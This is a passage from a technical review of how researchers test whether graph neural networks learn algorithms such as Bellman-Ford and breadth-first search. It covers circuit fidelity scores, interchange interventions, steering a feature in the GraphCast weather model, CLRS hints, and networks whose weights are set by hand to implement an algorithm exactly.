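The overlap between Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford is unsurprising, because both tasks require the same final output, each node's predecessor on the shortest path, and the network's accuracy on them is nearly the same. The network may well use one procedure for both, but the overlap doesn't show whether that procedure is Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm or something else. He and colleagues didn't derive an update rule from any of the seven circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations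 Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the responsible part of a network from interpreting what it computes, and only the first is complete for the seven-task network.

### An apparent misprint in the fidelity scores

To test these circuits, He and colleagues compared outputs with and without them. They took their combined score from *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of graph networks. The framework measures necessity by positive fidelity, the share of predictions that change when one removes the explanation, and sufficiency by negative fidelity, the share that change when one keeps only the explanation. A good explanation has positive fidelity near 1 and negative fidelity near 0.

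He and colleagues print the formulas as

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+(C) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v \neq \Phi_v^{\setminus C}\}, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-(C) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v \neq \Phi_v^{C}\},$$

where $\Phi^{\setminus C}$ is the network without the circuit and $\Phi^C$ is the circuit alone. The symbol **1** counts 1 for every node at which the condition in brackets holds. Subtracting the share of changed outputs from 1 gives the share of unchanged ones, which is the reverse of what the names mean. Amara and colleagues' formulas have an equals sign where these have "≠".

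Suppose a good circuit changes the output at 90 of 100 nodes when removed, and preserves it at 95 when kept alone. The combined score is the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻. Under the original definitions, these are 0.90 and 0.95, so the score is 0.92. Under the printed formulas, they are 0.10 and 0.05, so the score is 0.07. An empty circuit, whose removal changes nothing, could score close to 1 under the printed formulas.

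The mistake is probably only in the printed formulas. In the appendix captions, higher positive fidelity means more necessary and lower negative fidelity means more sufficient, consistent with Amara and colleagues. The separate accuracy plots don't depend on these formulas. Anyone reproducing the scores should still check the code first.

Even with the right formulas, fidelity measures how well a circuit matches the network, not how well it matches the correct answers. On 80-node graphs, the network gets only 36% of depth-first search right. A circuit that perfectly reproduced the network's outputs on these graphs would mostly reproduce mistakes, so calling it a "depth-first search circuit" would be misleading.

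### What the scores can miss

MINAR averages the scores over nodes before it takes the absolute value, so positive and negative scores can cancel. If patching a connection has an effect of 2 at half of the nodes and −2 at the other half, its average score is 0, the same as a connection with no effect. The corruption used for shortest paths makes this cancellation more likely. It raises the source's starting value by 1000 and lowers every other node's by 1000, so the factor $z_i' - z_i$ has opposite signs at different nodes.

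In the shortest-path network, the method still found the right ten connections. The other nodes usually far outnumber the source, and a connection with a low score can still enter the circuit as part of a path through a higher-scoring one. In a denser network, the method could miss important connections. He and colleagues note that another way of combining the scores could replace the mean, but with their example, a sum, the scores would cancel in the same way. Taking absolute values at each node first would prevent this cancellation.

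The printed scoring formula also leaves out the weight of the connection. In a language model, the components are often large blocks that add their outputs together, so a change in one reaches the next at full size. Between two single units, the change is multiplied by the weight $W_{ij}$. Without this factor, a connection with a weight of zero would get a high score if both of its units were active. The method found exactly ten connections, which suggests that the code accounts for the weight in some way.

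Keeping the graph unchanged causes a different problem. Whether a node is an articulation point depends only on which nodes share edges, and the only feature He and colleagues could erase was the position number that labels each node. Without labels, all nodes start the same. Since maximum aggregation doesn't count neighbours, all nodes with at least one neighbour stay the same in every round, so the network can no longer use the edges either. A connection with a high score may therefore help to tell nodes apart or to trace the links between them, and this corruption cannot show which.

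Deleting an edge would be a more direct test. He and colleagues mention changing the graph's structure as an option for articulation points and bridges. Some messages would then exist in only one of the two runs, so a researcher would have to decide how to score them. On the four-node graph, deleting the edge *b–a* should change the distance at *a* from 3 to 4 and leave *b* at 1.

### Replacing a value with a meaningful one

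Removing units shows that an output depends on them, but not that they carry a particular value. They may only supply a constant that later layers rely on. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives an example from a language model. Removing twelve selected neurons lowered the margin for the answer by 27%, and the group passed the usual comparison with random neurons. But when the researchers replaced the twelve neurons' values with those from other questions, almost nothing changed. The model depended on the neurons being active, but apparently didn't use them to distinguish one question from another.

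Researchers call such a swap between two valid inputs an interchange intervention. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the theory of causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler model of its steps, made the practice precise. Interchange interventions work well for studying algorithms because the algorithm predicts the new output exactly, as in the earlier example of overwriting the 4 at *a* with a 2.

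The outcome of such a swap in the ten-connection circuit can be worked out from the weights, so the experiment would add little. It would be much more informative in the seven-task network, whose weights nobody can read. The corruption used on that network sets all features to zero, which leaves the graph without a source. Researchers can use it to find out which connections matter for shortest paths, but not whether any of them holds a distance.

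### Scaling a feature in a weather model

The closest recent experiment on a large graph network concerns GraphCast, a weather model with 36.7 million parameters. Its nodes are 40,962 points on the globe, each with a state of 512 numbers, and it passes messages through 16 layers to predict the weather six hours ahead. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, first used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state as a sum of a few learned directions:

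$$h_v \approx b + \sum_{f} \alpha_{v,f}\, w_f.$$

They used 4,096 directions $w_f$, with at most 32 of the coefficients $\alpha_{v,f}$ above zero at any node. One direction in layer 8 detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit.

They then changed its strength during a forecast. Multiplying the coefficient by 1 + γ while keeping everything else, including the approximation error, gives

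$$h_v' = h_v + \gamma\, \alpha_{v,f}\, w_f.$$

They applied this intervention at every step of a ten-day forecast for Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. Positive values made the predicted storm stronger and negative values made it weaker, with larger effects for values further from zero. At γ = 0.5 the storm grew out of control, but at the other settings it kept roughly the same path and died out over land. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

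The graded response is better evidence than a removal test because it shows that later layers use the size of the coefficient. MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the forecasts were physically consistent. The pressure gradient largely determines the wind speed around the eye of a hurricane, and the two still matched at moderate settings, so the change did not simply add wind to the map. However, they caution that later layers may have repaired an unnatural state, in which case the match is better evidence about those layers than about the feature. They also don't report scaling other directions by similar amounts, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to this feature.

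*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) extends the analysis to all 16 layers, but it compares features with measured storm properties and doesn't alter the features. Neither study identifies the steps by which GraphCast turns one storm state into the next. There is also no short textbook algorithm that predicts what the coefficient should be after each layer, the way Bellman-Ford predicts the 7 at node *c*.

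## Comparing trained networks with a known correct implementation

When the intended algorithm is known, researchers can compare a trained network's steps with the correct ones. They can also set a second network's weights by hand so that it carries out the algorithm exactly, and then compare the two networks.

### The CLRS benchmark and its hints

Veličković and colleagues took the 30 algorithms in the CLRS benchmark from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The algorithms cover sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. When an input is not a graph, such as a list to be sorted, the benchmark derives a graph from it.

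Hints are the benchmark's term for the intermediate values of an algorithm's variables. A hint can belong to a node, an edge or the whole graph. The hints for Bellman-Ford include each node's distance so far and its predecessor, and those for quicksort include the left and right pointers.

*Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) describes how a network trains on them. At each step, the network encodes the inputs and the current hints, passes messages, and decodes a prediction of the new hints. After the last step it also predicts the output. In simplified form, the loss is

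$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\hat y, y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\hat z^{(t)}, z^{(t)}\big),$$

where *y* is the correct output, $z^{(t)}$ are the correct hints after step *t*, and the hats mark predictions. During training, the correct hints can replace the predicted ones as input to the next step with some probability, a practice known as teacher forcing. A network can also discard its predicted hints after each step, in which case they affect only the loss.

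### What a correctly predicted hint shows

If a network predicts the 7 at node *c* of the four-node graph after the second step, and does equally well on many other graphs, its step-by-step outputs match those of Bellman-Ford, not Dijkstra's algorithm. But the decoder may have performed part of the computation.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, point out that a surprising amount of computation happens in the decoders of these networks. One common type computes a score for each pair of nodes as

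$$W_3 \max\big(W_1 h_v,\ W_2 h_u + W_e\, w_{uv}\big).$$

If $W_2 h_u$ equals $-d_u$, $W_e w_{uv}$ equals $-w_{uv}$, and the first entry is always very low, the score is proportional to $-(d_u + w_{uv})$, so the neighbour with the highest score is the best predecessor. After the first step on the four-node graph, *s* holds 0 and *b* holds 1, so the scores for *a* are −4 through *s* and −3 through *b*. The decoder picks *b*, which is the right predecessor after the second step, even though the node states contain only the distances from the first step. A network could therefore be one step behind the algorithm and still predict every predecessor correctly.

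A hint may also have no effect on the next step, because each node's state also carries over between steps and can store the distance separately. If the network feeds its predicted hints back in, a researcher can test this by overwriting a hint, without knowing how the state stores information. If the next predictions don't change accordingly, the network is using the distance stored in the state.

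### Training without hints

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks without hints and got results competitive with the best methods that used them. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a later benchmark, cites several studies in which training on hints in the usual way did not necessarily help. How a network uses hints also matters. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova mention another 2023 method, Hint-ReLIC, which used hints differently and generalised much better to larger inputs.

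A high score is poor evidence that hints taught a network the prescribed algorithm if a network without hints does as well. Without hints, the benchmark's tasks for Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm have the same inputs and outputs. Mirjanić and colleagues note that the tasks then differ only in the number of steps, which the benchmark's experiments supply even at test time. A good score on the "Dijkstra" task therefore does not show whether the network finishes one node at a time, as Dijkstra's algorithm does.

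Four of the 30 tasks produce the same sorted result by different methods, so comparing them can show how much hints matter. Mirjanić and colleagues trained two kinds of network with hints and tested them on inputs four times larger than the training inputs. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Task | Triplet-GMPNN | Simpler message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 69.4% | 56.0% |
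| Bubble sort | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Quicksort | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Heapsort | 42.8% | 66.0% |

If the networks ignored the hints and just learned to sort, the scores in each column should be similar. In Triplet-GMPNN, they differ by up to 27 percentage points. However, heapsort scored lowest in Triplet-GMPNN and highest in the simpler network, some scores varied by more than 10 points between runs, and the four methods take different numbers of steps. The hints probably influence what these networks learn, but the table can't show that any of them learned the method it was trained on.

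### Translating an algorithm into weights

Saldyt and Kambhampati built networks whose algorithm they knew because they had chosen the weights themselves, a method they call neural compilation. Other researchers had already compiled algorithms into transformers, and Saldyt and Kambhampati describe their work as the first direct compilation for graph networks.

They compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into graph attention networks. These networks compute attention weights with a softmax, as graph transformers do, but give a weight of zero to pairs of nodes without an edge.

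First, they assigned a variable of the algorithm to each number in the node state:

$$h_v = (\text{distance},\ \text{visited},\ \text{predecessor},\ \text{own label}).$$

Labels are evenly spaced numbers. If *s*, *a*, *b* and *c* have the labels 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the state of *a* after two steps is (3, 1, 0.5, 0.25). Its distance is 3, the search has reached it (1), its predecessor is *b* (0.5), and its own label is 0.25.

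Next, they made the softmax act as a minimum. If the attention score for a neighbour is $-k(d_u + w_{uv})$ with a large *k*, nearly all the weight goes to the neighbour with the smallest sum. For *a* in the second step, the sums are 4 through *s* and 3 through *b*, so with *k* = 10, *b* gets a weight of 0.99995. The "visited" entries block neighbours that the search has not reached, and a node with no valid neighbour keeps its old state. The chosen neighbour's label becomes the node's predecessor.

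The standard network uses edge weights only to compute attention scores and in the decoder. It has no direct way to add the weight of the chosen edge to a node's distance, so Saldyt and Kambhampati added two linear layers that do this. (Their printed program adds the edge weight to the node's own distance, which would give *a* a value of 4 + 2 = 6. The selection rule below it correctly uses the neighbour's distance, so this looks like a slip.)

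Finally, the decoder turns the stored label *v* back into a choice of node by computing

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(-1000\,|p - v|\big),$$

where *p* lists all the labels. For *v* = 0.25, the differences are 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the second node, *a*, gets practically all the weight. Breadth-first search needs no distances, and each node picks the neighbour with the lowest label among those already reached.

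The smallest compiled network has only about 500 parameters, but much of the information in its state depends on single numbers being exact. On a graph of 64 nodes, the labels are 1/64 apart, and an error of 0.008 is enough to point to the wrong predecessor. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this the scalar bottleneck. Their compiled networks also use a table with one entry for every pair of nodes, so each network is built for one graph size.

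### Trained networks that are 87% accurate

For comparison, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 networks per algorithm on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested them on larger graphs. The algorithms included depth-first search, which they did not compile.

| Algorithm | With hints, average | With hints, best | Without hints, average | Without hints, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.82% | 99.71% | 98.74% | 100% |
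| Bellman-Ford | 86.59% | 92.24% | 90.14% | 91.80% |
| Depth-first search | 11.82% | 21.04% | 16.49% | 20.61% |

All three averages were higher without hints, so hints clearly weren't necessary. They may not have done any harm, though, because some of the networks with hints also had different regularisation settings, which lowered the averages for the first two algorithms.

The 87% for Bellman-Ford is an average over many networks. On a graph of 64 nodes, it means about nine wrong predecessors, and each one also makes the path wrong for every node further along it. Even the best network made mistakes on about 8% of nodes. The compiled network shows that graph attention networks can represent the algorithm, at least with the extra layers, so a lack of expressiveness doesn't explain these errors. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* likewise notes that common designs can express a correct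 solution, but that training doesn't find one that works well on unfamiliar inputs.

Saldyt and Kambhampati ran two experiments on designs closer to the compiled one. Adding the layers for edge weights raised the average for Bellman-Ford from 86.59% to 90.67% but left the best result almost unchanged, at 92.72%. They then trained networks with only four numbers per node, using 1,024 random starting points. The standard design averaged 38.97% on Bellman-Ford, and its best result was 59.13%. With the changes made for compilation, the average was 74.38% and the best result was 88.77%. None of the 1,024 runs found the exact solution, even though a network of that size can represent it.

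When the researchers trained the compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to 81% and 82% for the two algorithms. Results depended heavily on the order of the training examples, and the best runs stayed at 97.66% and 100%. For both algorithms, small changes to the weights raised the loss more around the compiled solution than around the trained ones. Gradient descent with noisy batches is likely to drift away from a solution this sensitive to weight changes.

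Because depth-first search scored low, the researchers hypothesized more generally that training works best for algorithms that many processors can carry out in parallel in few steps. Breadth-first search is one of these, while many computer scientists suspect that depth-first search is inherently sequential. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers gave breadth-first search longer sequences of hints by expanding one neighbour at a time, and it still scored 92.90%. They also gave depth-first search fewer kinds of hints, and it scored 11.66%. Errors spread further in depth-first search because an early mistake can change the order of everything after it, so the gap in accuracy may exaggerate how much worse the network learned the individual steps.

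### Measuring faithfulness

Saldyt and Kambhampati distinguish a learned algorithm's effectiveness, how often it gives the right answer, from its faithfulness, how closely its internal workings match the original algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses a related term to compare part of a network with a simpler approximation that researchers substitute for it. He is concerned that the approximation may work by a different mechanism, and gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can all produce the same result by different steps.

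Saldyt and Kambhampati use two measures. One is how accurately the network predicts the hints. For *N* nodes and *T* steps, a simple version for predecessors is

$$A_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{TN} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\hat z_v^{(t)} = z_v^{(t)}\}.$$

The other compares the attention weights $\alpha_{vu}$ of the trained network with those of the compiled one, $\alpha^*_{vu}$. One way to put this into a formula is the average overlap,

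$$S_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{TN} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \Big(1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_u \big|\alpha_{vu}^{(t)} - \alpha_{vu}^{*(t)}\big|\Big),$$

which is 1 if the two networks attend identically and 0 if they never attend to the same node. In the second step at *a*, the compiled network puts practically all its weight on *b*. If a trained network puts 0.6 on *b*, 0.3 on *s* and 0.1 on *a* itself, the overlap at that node is 0.6.

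The trained networks predicted hints well only in the first steps for both Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search, although they were much more accurate on breadth-first search. Their attention slightly resembled the compiled version's at first, then diverged. Across networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between effectiveness and faithfulness. They conclude that even high-performing networks don't run the intended algorithm faithfully and don't use hints as intended.

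The poor later hints support part of this conclusion. By default, these networks received their own predicted hints as input at the next step. If they had relied only on these hints, wrong hints would have led to wrong answers much more often, so they must have carried the necessary information in their states.

But low hint accuracy may also come from the decoder or from timing. Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that the networks for breadth-first search may keep track of visited nodes internally but fail to decode them. Suppose a network runs Bellman-Ford exactly but reports every predecessor one step late. On the four-node graph, it would get 8 of 12 predecessors right (67%) over the first three steps, and all four right at the end. Its score would be 100% if the scoring allowed for a constant delay. New probes trained on the frozen states could show whether those states contain the hint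 information.

### What tests on larger graphs can establish

Saldyt and Kambhampati count a network as faithful to an algorithm only if it stays accurate on larger inputs. An exact implementation of Bellman-Ford works on every graph, so any wrong answer shows that the network departs from the algorithm. Networks trained on depth-first search were about 99% accurate on graphs of the sizes used in training but about 12% accurate on larger ones, so they had not learned a general depth-first search.

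However, a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. Mirjanić and colleagues restored their simple network's accuracy on sparser graphs by scaling down the edge weights. That network may have followed Bellman-Ford approximately within a limited range of distances, rather than learned an unrelated procedure. Failures can also vary between networks with the same design and training data. On articulation points, their Triplet-GMPNN averaged 68% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. At least some of the five networks must have learned different functions, so the average doesn't describe any of them well.

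Success on larger graphs is weaker evidence than failure, because every correct algorithm gives the same answers, and an incorrect shortcut can also pass if it gives the right answers on the test graphs, as in the network that derived reachability from distance. Larger graphs may also require fewer search steps. If half of all pairs of nodes are joined at random, about one 16-node graph in ten contains a node more than two steps from the source, but fewer than one 64-node graph in a million does, because there are many more possible routes between nodes. A network that could only search two steps deep would therefore score almost perfectly on a test of breadth-first search on the larger graphs.

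Tests are more informative when they vary path length, the range of edge weights and the number of near-ties separately from the number of nodes. A long chain of nodes, for example, can expose a network that only works on short paths. Mirjanić and colleagues found that accuracy on Bellman-Ford fell as the number of steps increased. Stopping the network early also reduced its accuracy sharply, which they took as a sign that the network reaches new nodes at the same step as Bellman-Ford. But any message-passing procedure would lose accuracy if stopped early, because information from distant nodes cannot arrive sooner.

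### A different algorithm or a different encoding

The compiled network is only one of many correct solutions. Rescaling or reordering the numbers in its states would make the network's weights very different without changing the algorithm. The states also need not be proportional to the distances they encode. When Mirjanić and colleagues multiplied all the edge weights of a graph by the same factor, the network's states moved along a curve rather than a straight line as the factor changed.

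Comparing attention weights avoids the problem of reordered states but creates another. In the standard design, attention is one of the few places where edge weights can enter a node's state. Suppose a node divides its attention between itself, with a score and value of 0, and a neighbour with a score equal to the edge weight *w* and a value of 1. Its new state is

$$\frac{e^w}{1 + e^w},$$

which is 0.73 for *w* = 1 and 0.88 for *w* = 2. A later step can recover *w* from this number and add it to a distance. Such a network would spread its attention in order to pass on edge weights, while the compiled one concentrates it to pick a minimum. The overlap would be low even if both computed the same distances. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that trained networks may leak edge information through attention in this way, or leave the addition to the decoder. Part of the measured gap could then reflect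 the extra layers of the compiled network.

A trained network may also run a different correct algorithm. The two-way search that Xu and colleagues suggested for their monster game would differ from Bellman-Ford in most steps. In breadth-first search, the benchmark can even mark a valid answer as wrong. When a node has several possible predecessors at the same distance, the benchmark accepts only the one with the lowest label, although any of them gives a shortest path.

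One remedy is to compile several candidate programs, including simpler ones that make mistakes, and see which best fits the trained network. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite ALTA, a compiler for transformers, which researchers used to compare two programs for deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones. The trained transformers behaved like the program that adds up the list, which is imperfect, rather than the one that works step by step and is correct at every length. For Bellman-Ford, candidates could include a version that loses precision at long distances, one that reports its results a step late, and a two-way search.

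Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, compare trained transformers with a specification in a way that doesn't depend on one set of weights. They turn the specification into a causal model and search the trained network for internal variables that play the same roles. For the 87% networks, this would mean looking for any direction in the states that behaves like a distance when changed. As with probes, the search needs a limit on how flexible the mapping between the network and the model can be, and it should find no match in a network with random weights.
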